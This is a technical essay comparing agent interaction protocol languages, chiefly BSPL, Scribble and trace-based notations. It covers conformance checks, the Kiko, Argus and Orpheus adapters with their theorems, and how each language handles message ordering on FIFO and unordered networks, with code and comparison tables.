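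The check rejects some behaviour that looks harmless. In one example from Baldoni and colleagues, a role waits for a message from one partner and then one from another. An agent that waits for the messages in the opposite order can finish the conversation without trouble, but Baldoni and colleagues count that conversation as illegal. Under reception correctness, no agent could be at fault for the order in which correct messages reached it.

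Chopra and Singh had already criticized an earlier version of the check for rejecting a customer who sends a reminder to a slow merchant. They consider this customer conformant because sending a reminder leaves no commitment unmet. The two agents can also work together, since the merchant can ignore the reminder. Baldoni and colleagues reject unexpected messages because the receiver might be unable to handle them. The disagreement is partly about what an agent does with a message it does not recognize. The two groups later collaborated on *Choice, Interoperability, and Conformance in Interaction Protocols and Service Choreographies* (2009), which also covers how to edit a design so that it conforms.

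### One seller, two protocols

A reminder is a single message from outside the protocol. A real seller exchanges many such messages, because it also deals with suppliers, banks and its own staff.

Castagna and colleagues list five properties that an implementation must have to satisfy a protocol. One is fitness, which means that the protocol allows every sequence of messages the implementation produces. In their example, a seller sends a buyer a price and a description, and the buyer accepts or quits. A seller that sent the buyer anything else would violate the protocol. Another property, exhaustivity, requires every conversation in the protocol to be possible, so a buyer that could never accept would also violate the protocol. BSPL, by contrast, allows such a buyer.

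Chopra and colleagues test fitness on a seller that takes part in two protocols. In Pricing, it answers requests from buyers. In Catalog, it asks a provider about the newest products. The buyer knows nothing of Catalog, and the provider knows nothing of Pricing. In BSPL the two protocols are:

```
Pricing {
  role Buyer, Seller

  // a finished enactment has settled these
  parameter out ID key, out item, out price

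  // the buyer asks about an item
  Buyer → Seller: Request[out ID, out item]

  // the seller quotes a price for it
  Seller → Buyer: Offer[in ID, out price]
}

Catalog {
  role Seller, Provider

  // a finished enactment has settled these
  parameter out qID key, out req, out products

  // the seller asks what is new
  Seller → Provider: Query[out qID, out req]

  // the provider lists its newest products
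  Provider → Seller: Newest[in qID, in req, out products]
}
```

In this example, a buyer requests a fig, and the seller consults its provider before naming a price. The table shows the seller's history and whether each message complies with the protocol.

| Seller's observation | Correct in BSPL? | Part of Pricing? | Part of Catalog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives Request (ID 1, item fig) | Yes, the buyer sent it correctly | Yes | No |
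| Sends Query (qID 7, req fruit) | Yes, qID 7 is new | No | Yes |
| Receives Newest (qID 7, req fruit, products fig and plum) | Yes, the provider sent it correctly | No | Yes |
| Sends Offer (ID 1, price 10) | Yes, the seller knows ID 1 and has not set a price | Yes | No |

For the seller's role, Pricing allows only a Request followed by an Offer, and Catalog allows only a Query followed by a Newest. The full history of four messages fits neither, so Chopra and colleagues conclude that the seller violates both protocols. In BSPL, the seller complies with both, because a message's correctness depends on its schema and the sender's history, not on which protocol lists it.

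The designer could merge Pricing and Catalog into one protocol that the seller might comply with. Chopra and colleagues object that this would tie the buyer to a provider it has never heard of and force a company to merge its internal protocols with those it uses for trade. The merged protocol may also be unworkable, because either the buyer's Request or the seller's Query could come first and no single agent decides which. The language of Castagna and colleagues rules it out for this reason.

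Castagna and colleagues have an answer to the original charge, though. They write that their paper deals with single sessions, where a session is one run among a limited group of participants. The participants may carry on several sessions at once, and something outside the protocol manages them. On that reading, fitness applies to one session at a time. The Request and the Offer fit Pricing, the Query and the Newest fit Catalog, and the seller violates neither protocol. The charge holds only if fitness covers everything an agent does, which would be an absurd demand and probably not what they meant.

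A smaller objection remains, which is that the seller's messages have to be sorted into sessions. If this happens outside the protocol, the agents need a separate agreement about it, which violates fullness. BSPL uses keys to sort the messages. But fitness rules out one kind of misbehaviour that BSPL allows. A seller that answers a request for a fig with a price and forty advertisements breaks no rule of Pricing in BSPL, but it fails the test of fitness if it sends the advertisements within the session.

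## Why does an agent that implements its interface comply?

Whether implementing its interface makes an agent comply depends on what the interface is. In Scribble, a protocol language from a rival tradition, the interface is an outline of the role's messages, with a monitor to catch deviations. In *Kiko*, the interface is software that offers the programmer only the messages the protocol currently allows.

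### Skeletons in Scribble

Scribble uses session types. An ordinary type in a programming language limits the values that a variable can hold, and a session type limits the messages that a program can send and receive, including their order. The designer writes one protocol for the whole interaction, and Scribble's tools derive a projection for each role, which is the protocol as that role sees it. Chopra and colleagues wrote the purchase in Scribble and obtained this projection for the buyer (the comments are new):

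```
local protocol Purchase_Buyer(role Buyer, role Seller) {
  // ask for an item
  Request() to Seller;
  // wait for a price
  Offer() from Seller;

  choice at Buyer {
    // agree, wait for the item, then pay
    Accept() to Seller;
    Deliver() from Seller;
    Payment() to Seller;
  } or {
    // or decline
    Reject() to Seller;
  }
}
```

The projection is a skeleton to which the programmer adds the code that picks an item and chooses whether to accept or reject. The seller's skeleton has the same steps with sending and receiving swapped. It contains the same choice, but the seller cannot make it and must be ready for either answer.

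Scribble checks a running agent by turning the projection into a finite state machine. Each transition specifies a message's name, its data types and the other party. A message that matches no transition from the current state violates the protocol, so the machine would detect a buyer that paid before receiving an offer.

The machine checks the type of the data but not what the data are about. In a travel-booking example from Scribble's designers, the customer's query contains a journey, but the machine records only that the customer sends a string of text. Chopra and colleagues wrote a pricing protocol in which the request and the offer both name an item. The seller's machine accepts a request for a fig followed by an offer of jam, because "fig" and "jam" are both strings.

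A seller that fills in its skeleton therefore complies with the Scribble protocol, but the protocol doesn't require the two items to match. The seller's programmer could privately add a check that they do, but buyers couldn't count on it. The critics have a stake in how Scribble compares with BSPL, since one of them, Singh, created BSPL, but the travel-booking machine comes from Scribble's own designers. The criticism doesn't apply to Scribble's control over message order, which holds as long as the network delivers each agent's messages in the order sent.

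In BSPL, a role's projection is the set of messages that it sends or receives. For the buyer in Purchase, that set contains all six of the protocol's messages. The set has no sequence for the programmer to follow, so something else has to work out, after every message, what the agent may send next.

### Filling in forms

Christie and colleagues use an adapter for this, a component between the agent's decision logic and the network. The same adapter works for any BSPL protocol. The programmer supplies a configuration with the agents' roles and network addresses, and writes one or more decision makers, functions that contain the principal's private logic.

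When the seller's offer arrives in the fig purchase, the buyer's adapter adds it to the stored history, which already contains the request. The adapter then checks each of the buyer's messages against the rule for sending and produces a form for every message that passes. A form is a message with the "in" parameters copied from the history and the "out" parameters left blank.

| Form | Filled in by the adapter | Left for the programmer |
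|---|---|---|
| Accept | ID 1, item fig, price 10 | decision, address |
| Reject | ID 1, item fig, price 10 | decision, OK |
| Request | nothing | ID, item |

The Request form is available because the buyer may start another purchase at any time. There is no Payment form because nobody has delivered anything.

The adapter passes the forms to a decision maker. The one below adapts an example from Christie and colleagues to the six-message Purchase, and it accepts any price under 20:

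```
@adapter.decision
def answer_offers(enabled):
    for accept in enabled.messages(Accept):
        if accept["price"] < 20:
            # complete the acceptance
            accept.bind(decision="yes", address="5 Elm Street")
        else:
            # find the rejection for the same purchase and complete that
            reject = next(enabled.messages(Reject, ID=accept["ID"]))
            reject.bind(decision="no", OK="declined")
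```

When this function finishes, the adapter collects the completed forms, checks them, records them in the history and sends them. The function doesn't receive or send messages or keep track of the purchase.

By default, the adapter calls a decision maker whenever the agent sends or receives a message, but the programmer can choose another trigger. Chopra and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that pays at 17:00 each day, and only for items whose shipment notice has arrived. The protocol in that example allows earlier payment, so waiting is the principal's own policy and belongs in the decision maker.

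### A decision maker that accepts and rejects

Suppose a programming mistake causes the decision maker to complete both Accept and Reject for ID 1. Either message would be correct on its own, but they exclude each other because both create "decision". The adapter detects the conflict by comparing the completed messages with each other and sends neither. The history does not change, so both forms remain available for another attempt.

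More precisely, let T be the set of completed messages. Let Oₘ and Nₘ be the "out" and "nil" parameters of message m. The adapter sends T if every message in it passes the rule for sending and, for any two different messages m and n about the same purchase,

Oₘ ∩ (Oₙ ∪ Nₙ) = ∅.

In words, no message in the set may create a value that another message also creates or requires to be absent. For Accept and Reject, the intersection contains "decision". (The published definition omits the word "different". Read literally, it makes every message that creates a value conflict with itself.)

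The adapter sends either the whole set or none of it. If the faulty decision maker had also accepted nine unrelated offers in the same call, the adapter would hold back those nine acceptances too. Christie and colleagues argue that sending only a compatible part of the set would be arbitrary and could lead to results the programmer did not intend. A buyer choosing gifts, for example, may want to accept the best combination of offers and reject the rest in one decision. The network can still lose some of the messages after the adapter sends them.

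The adapter also checks incoming messages and discards any that contradict the history. The formal definition is stricter than the prose explanation. Under it, the adapter rejects an incoming message if one of its "out" parameters already appears in the history, even with the same value. If a message that repeats the purchase's ID arrives before the request that created the ID, the adapter discards the request and any information that only the request contained. The later *Orpheus* model has a better rule, under which the adapter accepts a message if the message and the history have the same value for every parameter they share.

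### Three theorems about Kiko

Christie and colleagues prove three theorems about a mathematical model of these agents. Let μ be a system of agents that implements protocol P. A state of μ consists of the histories of all its agents. Let S be the set of states μ can reach and E(P) the set of enactments P allows. A state s simulates an enactment E, written s ~ E, if the histories in s match those in E and every further step of the system matches some continuation of E that P allows.

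Theorem 1 is that the system reaches only valid states:

for every s in S, there is an E in E(P) such that s ~ E.

In outline, the proof starts with empty histories, which match an enactment in which nothing has happened, and shows that no step can lead outside the protocol. When the network moves a message, no history changes. When an agent receives a message, it adds the message to its history. BSPL always allows this because another agent sent the message correctly.

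The remaining kind of step is a decision, which may add several messages at once, whereas a BSPL enactment grows by one message at a time. We therefore need to show that the agent could have sent the messages one after another. Take two messages, m and n, about the same purchase, and let K be the parameters that the agent knows beforehand. After sending m, it knows K ∪ Oₘ. Message n still has all its "in" parameters, because the agent never forgets any. It also needs

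(Oₙ ∪ Nₙ) ∩ (K ∪ Oₘ) = ∅.

The rule for sending covers the part of this condition that involves K, and the comparison within T covers the part that involves Oₘ. The same reasoning applies to larger sets.

Theorem 2 is that comparing the completed messages with each other is enough. Christie and colleagues call the step with the full check Decide and the step with the shorter check Decide₂, and they prove

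Decide₂ ≡ Decide.

The adapter computed the forms from the current history, so each form has already passed the rule for sending. The decision maker cannot alter the values that the adapter filled in, and the history does not change while the decision maker runs, so checking the messages against the history again would give the same answer. The adapter is faster because it checks only the set of completed messages, which is usually much smaller than the agent's whole history.

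Theorem 3 is that the adapter doesn't rule out anything the protocol allows:

for every E in E(P), there are decision makers with which μ can reach a state s such that s ~ E,

assuming that every sent message arrives. To see why, list the events of E in order. Whenever an agent sends a message in E, the rule for sending allows it, so the adapter offers the corresponding form. We can write a decision maker that completes that form with the values from E. The network can then deliver the messages in the order that E requires. (This step needs the more lenient check on incoming messages, since E may contain a late request.)

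Theorem 3 matters because an adapter that blocked every message would also satisfy Theorem 1. Theorem 3 does not mean that every agent can produce every enactment. For example, a buyer's agent that rejects all offers will never reach a delivery.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems apply to a real agent only if its adapter works as the model describes and the agent sends all its messages through it. A decision maker is ordinary Python code, so a seller's decision maker could open its own network connection and offer a hat to a buyer who had requested a ball. The adapter couldn't stop that message, and the buyer can't see whether the seller uses an adapter at all. Kiko therefore gives programmers good reason to trust their own agents but much less reason to trust anyone else's.

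The history must also survive crashes, because the model assumes that agents only add to their histories. Suppose a seller offers a fig at 10 and then restarts with an empty history. If the buyer's request arrives again, which BSPL permits, the adapter will produce a new Offer form. The seller might now ask for 12, and the purchase would have two prices even though the adapter checked both offers. A real adapter therefore needs to save each message to permanent storage before sending it.

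Decisions must run atomically, meaning that nothing else changes the history after the adapter computes the forms and before it records the result. Suppose two decision makers run at the same time, and one accepts the offer for ID 1 while the other rejects it. Each produces a single message, so neither set conflicts with itself, and the shorter check would pass both. Christie and colleagues note that running decision makers in parallel would make better use of modern hardware, but the adapter would then have to check each set against the history, which could be slower.

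The shorter check also depends on fresh keys, even when decisions are atomic. The Request form has a blank ID, so the adapter can't tell in advance which purchase it will belong to. If the decision maker fills in ID 1 again, this time with jam as the item, the new request conflicts with the earlier one for a fig. The full check would catch this, but the shorter check would miss it because it covers only the new messages. Theorem 2 therefore holds only if decision makers never reuse an ID.

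### Agents with goals

Another approach is to program agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. In Jason, a well-known language for doing this, an agent has beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. Jason does not support protocols, so a programmer typically writes a plan for each incoming message, such as one that sends the goods when an acceptance arrives. In *Jason+BSPL*, Baldoni, Christie and colleagues (2024) object that such plans mix the protocol's rules with the principal's decisions. If a message depends on two others that may arrive in either order, the programmer has to write a plan for each order.

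Their alternative starts from what the agent wants to achieve. A merchant's plan for quoting a price looks roughly like this:

```
+!send_quote(Id, Item, Customer)
    // may the merchant send this quote now?
    : enabled(quote(Id, Item, out))
    // choose a price
    <- !complete(quote(Id, Item, Price));
    // check the quote and send it
       !attempt(quote(Id, Item, Price)).
```

A tool generates the adapter, which answers the "enabled" query and carries out the attempt. The programmer decides when the merchant should want to send a quote and how it sets the price.

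*Orpheus* (Baldoni, Christie and colleagues) gives this approach a formal semantics. An attempt to send both an acceptance and a rejection fails, as it does in Kiko. The sending rule in *Orpheus* compares the messages only with each other, and the example plans have Jason's "atomic" label, which keeps other plans from running while they run. A short demonstration paper, also called *Orpheus* (Baldoni, Christie and colleagues, 2025), uses the approach for a contractor that collects proposals, accepts the best one and rejects the others.

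Kiko computes every message that the agent may send, whereas a plan in Jason+BSPL or Orpheus checks only the messages it needs. Baldoni and colleagues expect the narrower check to save work but have not measured the difference. The "enabled" query in their plans must match the message schema exactly, and a missing or extra parameter silently stops the plan from running. An agent with this bug still complies because it sends nothing, but its programmer may have trouble finding the cause.

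In *Argus*, Christie, Singh and Chopra keep the older style of reacting to messages but generate the plans from the protocol. In one example, a teaching assistant can grade a test question only after receiving the student's answer and the professor's solution. The tool writes one plan for when the answer arrives last and another for when the solution does. Both lead to the same piece of code, where a comment marks where the programmer should calculate the grade. The adapter checks each outgoing message, so it blocks forbidden ones even if the programmer edits the generated code badly. The software, not BSPL, limits an Argus agent to one role.

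Christie and colleagues used both Argus and plain Jason to implement a procedure for ordering laboratory tests specified by HL7, a health standards body. Their protocol has four roles and three ways of collecting a sample. They recorded nine programming errors in the Jason version: four inconsistent names, four cases of parameters in the wrong order or number, and one syntax error. They expect tools like Argus to reduce or eliminate most of these. That is plausible, since the names and parameters would come from a single specification, but they do not report an error count for the Argus version.

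### What survives a change of protocol

If the adapter handles the protocol's rules, the programmer's code should need few changes when those rules change. Christie and colleagues test this in *Kiko* with a purchase in which the seller delivers after payment. The buyer first pays the seller directly, and the designer then switches to bank transfers:

```
// before: the buyer pays the seller directly
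Buyer → Seller: Buy[in ID, in item, in price, out payment]

// after: the buyer agrees to the price
Buyer → Seller: Accept[in ID, in price, out acceptance]
// and asks its bank to pay
Buyer → Bank: RequestTransfer[in ID, in price, out txinfo]
// and the bank pays the seller
Bank → Seller: Transfer[in ID, in txinfo, out payment]

// the same before and after
Seller → Buyer: Deliver[in ID, in payment, out delivery]
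```

The seller's decision maker completes Deliver forms. The adapter used to produce a Deliver form when Buy arrived and now produces one when Transfer arrives, because either message supplies the payment. The seller's decision logic does not change. In the older style, the seller would have a plan triggered by Buy. That plan would never run under the new protocol, so the programmer would have to write another for Transfer.

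The other models come with their own examples, some of which use NetBill, a protocol for buying goods online.

| Change to the protocol | Model | Change to the existing decision logic |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays through a bank | Kiko | None for the seller |
| The seller may withdraw an offer | Kiko | None for the buyer |
| Payment must come before the goods | Jason+BSPL | One parameter replaced in the plan for sending goods |
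| The goods no longer have to wait for an acceptance | Orpheus | One parameter deleted from the plan for sending goods |
| Any change that affects the skeleton | Argus | Edit the skeleton, or regenerate it and move the code across |

The designers of these models chose examples that favour agents whose own decisions stay the same. In the bank-transfer purchase, the buyer's programmer has to write new code for Accept and RequestTransfer, and somebody has to build an agent for the bank. The seller's configuration must include the new protocol and the bank's address. The designer must also remove Buy or make it exclude the transfer, because otherwise the buyer and the bank could each create a payment for the same purchase.

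Even the seller's logic will keep working only if it doesn't depend on the kind of payment value it receives. If Buy supplied a card authorization and Transfer supplies a bank reference, a decision maker that verifies the card before delivering will fail. The adapter will still offer the Deliver form, because it checks only that a payment value exists.

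## What must the network guarantee?

An adapter can check every message its agent sends, but it cannot control when the message arrives. If a protocol works only when messages arrive in a particular order, the agents may get stuck even if they all send correct messages. The designer of a protocol language therefore has to choose how much to assume about the network.

### Three kinds of delivery

With synchronous delivery, an agent cannot send until the receiver is ready, so two messages can never cross.

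With FIFO ("first in, first out") delivery, the sender doesn't wait, but messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. TCP, which carries much of the Internet's traffic, provides this between two connected programs. FIFO doesn't guarantee any order among messages from different senders.

With unordered asynchronous delivery, any message may overtake any other.

Chopra and colleagues assume unordered delivery, in which the network may delay, reorder or lose messages. They require only that every message it delivers was sent by an agent and arrives uncorrupted. Under the accompanying rules for agents, an agent sends without waiting for the receiver (nonblocking emission) and receives a message whenever the network delivers it, so it cannot choose the order (anytime reception). A lost message does not make any agent noncompliant, though the agents may need a way to recover from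 it.

Most protocol languages assume more of the network. In the 2022 dissertation *Information-based Decentralized Systems*, Christie suggests they do so because reliable, ordered messages let programmers treat each program as a simple sequence of events. Christie objects that communication at a distance doesn't work like this, and that independent agents can add their own delays.

### Want, then WillPay

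In the simplest of three examples from Chopra and colleagues, a buyer sends Want, which names an item, and then WillPay, which names an amount. A language that specifies the order of messages would write this as "Want, then WillPay". The buyer must send the messages in that order, and the seller must receive them in that order.

On an unordered network, WillPay may arrive first. Under anytime reception, the seller then receives a message that its part doesn't allow yet, which violates reception correctness even though the buyer did nothing wrong. Scribble and the language of Castagna and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming FIFO delivery.

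The BSPL version needs no such assumption:

```
WantWillPay {
  role Buyer, Seller

  // a finished enactment has settled these
  parameter out ID key, out item, out price

  // the buyer names an item
  Buyer → Seller: Want[out ID, out item]

  // the buyer names an amount for it
  Buyer → Seller: WillPay[in ID, in item, out price]
}
```

The buyer must send Want before WillPay because WillPay needs an item from Want. But the seller may receive the messages in either order. If WillPay arrives first, the seller learns the ID, the item and the price from it, and learns nothing new from Want when it arrives.

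Alternatively, the seller can leave WillPay in a buffer until Want arrives. *Implementability of Global Distributed Protocols modulo Network Architectures* (Li and Wies, 2026) defines reception this way. Under this definition, "Want, then WillPay" runs unchanged on an unordered network. The example therefore shows a need for FIFO only if we accept anytime reception.

Other protocols need FIFO even with a buffer. Li and Wies give the example of an agent that sends any number of identical messages and then a closing message. FIFO ensures that the closing message arrives last; otherwise, a receiver that finds it in the buffer cannot tell whether earlier messages are still on the way.

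Li and Wies developed an exact test of whether a protocol can run on a given network and proved the test correct in Rocq, a proof-checking system. It covers five kinds of network, none of which loses or duplicates messages. They ran it on benchmarks that included 16 protocols from two earlier tools. All 16 work when messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent (FIFO). On an unordered network, five work, ten fail, and the checker timed out on one.

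Adding more order can also break a protocol. Some networks put everything sent to an agent into a single queue, and the agent must take whatever is at the front. If a buyer needs a message from one seller for its next step, but a message from another seller got into the queue first, the buyer is stuck. On an unordered network with a buffer, it could pick out the message it needed. Three of the five protocols that work on an unordered network fail with a single queue.

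### Four meanings of "then"

A protocol is realizable if its roles jointly produce exactly the runs it specifies, with each role acting only on its own part and its own observations. Whether a protocol is realizable depends on the network and on what the designer means by "p, then q".

Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues (2019), in *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols*, illustrate the ambiguity of "before" with a traveller called Alice. She has booked Bob's apartment through an online platform and then finds a better one, owned by Carol. The platform charges for a night at the old apartment unless the guest cancels before making a new reservation. Alice sends the cancellation to Bob and then the reservation to Carol, but the reservation arrives first, so she has to pay. Alice took "before" to mean the order in which she sent the messages, but the platform also applied it to the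 order in which they were received.

Each message has a sending event and a receiving event, so "p, then q" can be read in four ways. The table gives Ferrando and colleagues' results for Alice's messages, which go to different receivers, and for a pair such as Want and WillPay, which go to the same receiver. "Sender order" means the network delivers each agent's messages in the order sent, even when they go to different receivers.

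| Reading of "p, then q" | Alice, unordered | Alice, sender order | Want and WillPay, unordered | Want and WillPay, sender order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is sent before q is sent | exact | exact | partial | exact |
| p is sent before q is received | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| p is received before q is sent | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| p is received before q is received | fails | exact | partial | exact |

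"Exact" means the roles produce all the specified runs and no others. "Partial" means they produce only specified runs, but not all of them. Ferrando and colleagues call these strong and weak enactability.

Alice controls the order in which she sends her messages, so she can always satisfy a "sent before sent" requirement. She cannot ensure that Bob receives the cancellation before she writes to Carol, because she doesn't know when it arrives. Chopra and colleagues point out that FIFO delivery between each pair of agents doesn't help, because her messages to Bob and Carol travel on different channels.

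"Received before sent" does work when the same agent receives p and sends q. A seller that makes an offer only after receiving a request satisfies it on any network. Alice's protocol could use the same idea. Bob would confirm the cancellation in a message that creates a "cancelled" parameter, and the reservation would need "cancelled" as an "in" parameter. This adds a message and some waiting, but it meets the platform's requirement.

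Ferrando and colleagues prefer to take the platform into account. They argue that a protocol designed to work on any network may become too complex or hard to maintain, and that designers can simplify it if they know what the network guarantees. This makes sense in Alice's example, where everyone uses the same platform. It is less attractive when agents may communicate over networks unknown to the designer.

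The two groups also differ over partial results. Chopra and colleagues call "Want, then WillPay" unrealizable on an unordered network, while three of the four entries in the table are partial. A partial result means only that some permitted runs never happen, not that anything goes wrong.

### A payment through the bank

In the second example, a seller makes an offer to a buyer. The buyer sends an acceptance to the seller and then instructs its bank to pay, and the bank transfers the money to the seller.

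The transfer may reach the seller before the acceptance does. FIFO cannot prevent this, because the buyer sends the acceptance and the bank sends the transfer. A protocol that requires the seller to receive the acceptance first therefore fails under anytime reception. Chopra and colleagues report that the language of Castagna and colleagues rejects the protocol for this reason.

Scribble accepts a protocol in which the seller receives an acceptance from the buyer and a payment from the bank. The seller's program waits for the acceptance on the buyer's channel and takes nothing from the bank's channel until it arrives. Chopra and colleagues consider this a disguised violation of anytime reception, because the software reorders messages to suit the program. They also object that it interferes with the seller's decisions, since a seller might want to start packing as soon as it has the money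 and Scribble prevents this.

In BSPL, the transfer carries the purchase's ID, the price and the payment instruction, so the seller can use it whenever it arrives:

```
// the seller offers an item at a price
Seller → Buyer: Offer[out ID, out item, out price]

// the buyer agrees
Buyer → Seller: Accept[in ID, in item, in price, out decision]

// and tells its bank to pay
Buyer → Bank: Instruct[in ID, in price, in decision, out instruction]

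// the bank sends the money to the seller
Bank → Seller: Transfer[in ID, in price, in instruction, out OK]
```

Waiting for the acceptance can delay the seller, though it is not an error. The delay does no harm if the seller would do nothing before seeing the acceptance anyway. But if the acceptance never arrives, the seller's program will never act on a payment it has already received, which seems a good reason to prefer the BSPL version on an unreliable network.

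### Payment and shipment that cross

The third example is what Chopra and colleagues call flexible purchase, in which the payment and the shipment are allowed to cross.

The language of Castagna and colleagues has an operator for "in any order", but it treats this as a choice between two sequences: payment then shipment, or shipment then payment. One role has to make the choice, and the other has to learn what it was. Suppose the buyer chooses. If the buyer pays first, the seller learns the choice from the payment. If the buyer decides to wait for the shipment, the seller has no way to learn this. The purchase deadlocks because the seller is waiting for payment while the buyer is waiting for shipment.

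This is a nonlocal choice, meaning that agents must make matching choices without knowing what the others chose. The language rejects the protocol as unrealizable. Scribble rejects it too, because it requires the role that makes a choice to send the first message in every branch. Some research versions of Scribble have an operator for parallel messages, but Chopra and colleagues hypothesize that this operator has the same problem.

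They also say that the language of Ferrando and colleagues rejects flexible purchase because of a nonlocal choice. The published definitions suggest a different explanation. Ferrando and colleagues keep the "in any order" operator when they derive each role's part, so the buyer's part is to send the payment and receive the shipment in either order, and no choice arises. If "then" means "sent before sent", the roles produce only permitted runs, including the one in which the messages cross. They still do not produce every permitted run, because this reading also lets the seller ship before it receives the request. The seller's part rules out that run, which a shop would not need.

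BSPL accepts flexible purchase. Neither role has to choose a sequence, because the protocol doesn't contain any.

### Session types that allow messages to cross

Session types, the theory behind Scribble, have developed since 2020. In *Mixed Choice in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types*, Bocchi, Hu and colleagues (2026) agree that the classical theory excludes messages that cross between two roles, and call this a long-standing open problem. They extend Scribble with mixed choice, which lets a role either send or receive a message.

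Their version suits the withdrawn offer, where an acceptance and a withdrawal may cross and only one should count. A simplified protocol might look like this:

```
mixed {
  // the buyer accepts, and the seller delivers
  Accept() from Buyer to Seller;
  Deliver() from Seller to Buyer;
} or {
  // the seller withdraws its offer
  Rescind() from Seller to Buyer;
}
```

The sender in the second branch, here the seller, decides the outcome. If it receives the acceptance before sending a withdrawal, the sale goes ahead. If it sends the withdrawal first, its software discards any acceptance that arrives later. The buyer learns the result by receiving either the delivery or the withdrawal. BSPL's "nil" parameters do not resolve this conflict.

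Discarding stale messages is less suitable for flexible purchase, where the payment and the shipment should both count, because the seller's software could discard the buyer's payment.

Barbanera and Dezani-Ciancaglini (2026), in *Asynchronous Multiparty Sessions with Mixed Choice*, keep both messages. In their example, a client sends a request just as the server sends a message to halt. The server still answers that request, and then both stop. Flexible purchase fits the same pattern. After the request, the two roles are:

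```
Buyer:   send Payment, then receive Shipment
         or receive Shipment, then send Payment

Seller:  send Shipment, then receive Payment
         or receive Payment, then send Shipment
```

If both roles send first, each then waits for a message already on its way. These roles pass Barbanera and Dezani-Ciancaglini's check, which guarantees that no role gets stuck and no message is left unread at the end.

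Both of these 2026 theories still assume FIFO delivery between each pair of agents. Li and Wies do not assume FIFO, but they require each choice to be made by a single sender, so they still exclude flexible purchase. They impose this restriction because earlier work showed that, without it, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a protocol is realizable.

### Five languages compared

Chopra and colleagues used these examples and several others to compare five languages. Trace-C is their name for the language of Castagna and colleagues, and Trace-F is their name for that of Ferrando and colleagues. HAPN, the Hierarchical Agent Protocol Notation, is a graphical language in which designers draw protocols as nested state machines. Their results were:

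| Criterion | Scribble | Trace-C | Trace-F | HAPN | BSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances: can several runs overlap? | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Integrity: does information stay consistent within a run? | No | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Social meaning: do messages support commitments? | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Concurrency: can messages cross? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
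| Extensibility: can an agent use several protocols at once? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Asynchrony: does it work without synchronous delivery? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unordered delivery: does it work without FIFO? | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The test for instances was a buyer that asks for the price of a fig and then the price of jam. BSPL's keys let the two exchanges overlap in any way. The other four languages can repeat the exchange in a loop, but the buyer must receive the offer for the fig before asking about the jam. HAPN fails on concurrency because it assumes synchronous delivery. It allows either the payment or the shipment to come first, but they cannot both be in transit at once.

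BSPL gets "Yes" in every row, but its creator, Singh, chose the criteria with two other people. The three do explain why each criterion matters for decentralized systems, and they thank Raymond Hu, Viviana Mascardi and Angelo Ferrando, who work on the rival languages, for comments on drafts. Hu also co-wrote the 2026 extension of Scribble.

The rows overlap, so BSPL's lead is smaller than it looks. Social meaning, as Chopra and colleagues define it, depends on instances and integrity, so a language that does badly on those two also does badly on social meaning. The extensibility result depends on applying fitness to everything an agent does, which Castagna and colleagues probably did not intend.

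Two other rows now need qualifying. The "No" for concurrency is still right for the versions tested, but no longer for session types in general. The "No" for unordered delivery depends on anytime reception, because the buffers of Li and Wies let some order-based protocols run without FIFO. Trace-F has an unordered setting, but Chopra and colleagues tested it mainly with FIFO because they considered it too weak in the unordered setting to express Want and WillPay.

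The rows for instances and integrity are better supported. None of the 2026 papers gives messages keys like BSPL's, and a shop needs some way to tell thousands of overlapping purchases apart.

### The end-to-end argument

Chopra and colleagues oppose having the network put messages in order, citing an argument about network design that Saltzer, Reed and Clark published in 1984. If only the programs at the two ends can perform a function fully and correctly, they must still do that work even when part of the function is built into the network. Building it in also adds overhead for all programs, including those that don't need the function.

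Applied to protocols, the argument is that FIFO is not enough, because the bank's transfer can still overtake the buyer's acceptance. FIFO also unnecessarily orders unrelated messages, so a delayed request for jam holds up an unrelated greeting that the buyer sends after it. Small connected devices may not have the memory FIFO needs to hold messages that arrive early, and the delay it adds matters in financial trading.

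The argument is strongest for those devices and for protocols with three or more parties. It is weaker for two companies whose agents communicate over TCP, since TCP already gives them FIFO delivery. Bocchi and colleagues say that their model reflects such systems. The argument also doesn't rule out buffers, as long as each agent keeps its own. An agent that holds a message until it needs it does the work at the end of the network, where Saltzer and colleagues wanted it done.

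Chopra and colleagues' deeper objection is that order-based languages describe each run as a single sequence of events, as if somebody could watch the whole system. In BSPL, a run consists of a separate history for each role. Li and Wies defend the global view as a useful fiction. A designer who writes the sending and receiving of each message as one step cannot leave a message without a receiver, and a tool can then check whether real agents could follow the design.

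### Harder to write

The comparison leaves out ease of use, where BSPL does less well. Winikoff, Yadav and Padgham, who designed HAPN, tried writing protocols in BSPL and found it "more of a core calculus than a usable notation", as Chopra and colleagues report. Winikoff and his colleagues also ran a user study of how easily people could read, understand and write protocols, but it covered only HAPN and two older graphical notations, so their verdict on BSPL rests on their own experience.

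BSPL's designers partly agree. In their paper on tools for the language, Chopra and colleagues describe BSPL as something like "an assembly language for operational protocols". Assembly language is the low-level code that other programming languages are translated into. They concede that BSPL does not separate information that matters to the business from information that only coordinates the agents, such as a parameter used only to make Accept and Reject mutually exclusive. They propose that people write in a higher-level language such as Langshaw and that software generate the BSPL from it.

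Tools are another weakness. In 2018, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi compared approaches to monitoring patients at home, using ten criteria that mostly concerned tools. According to Chopra and colleagues, programmers' editors supported HAPN and trace expressions, the family that includes Trace-F, but not BSPL. Trace expressions also did better than HAPN and BSPL at letting a system adapt itself. Here, too, the people who chose the criteria had helped develop the approach that did well.

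Session types have the longest record of practical use. Li and Wies count implementations of order-based frameworks in more than a dozen programming languages. Bocchi and colleagues built tools that check a protocol and then generate much of each role's code in Erlang, a language for systems that must keep running. They used these tools to rebuild part of the client software for RabbitMQ, a widely used messaging system. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that comparing languages by what they can verify and how easily programmers can write correct agents in them would highlight the strengths of BSPL's rivals.

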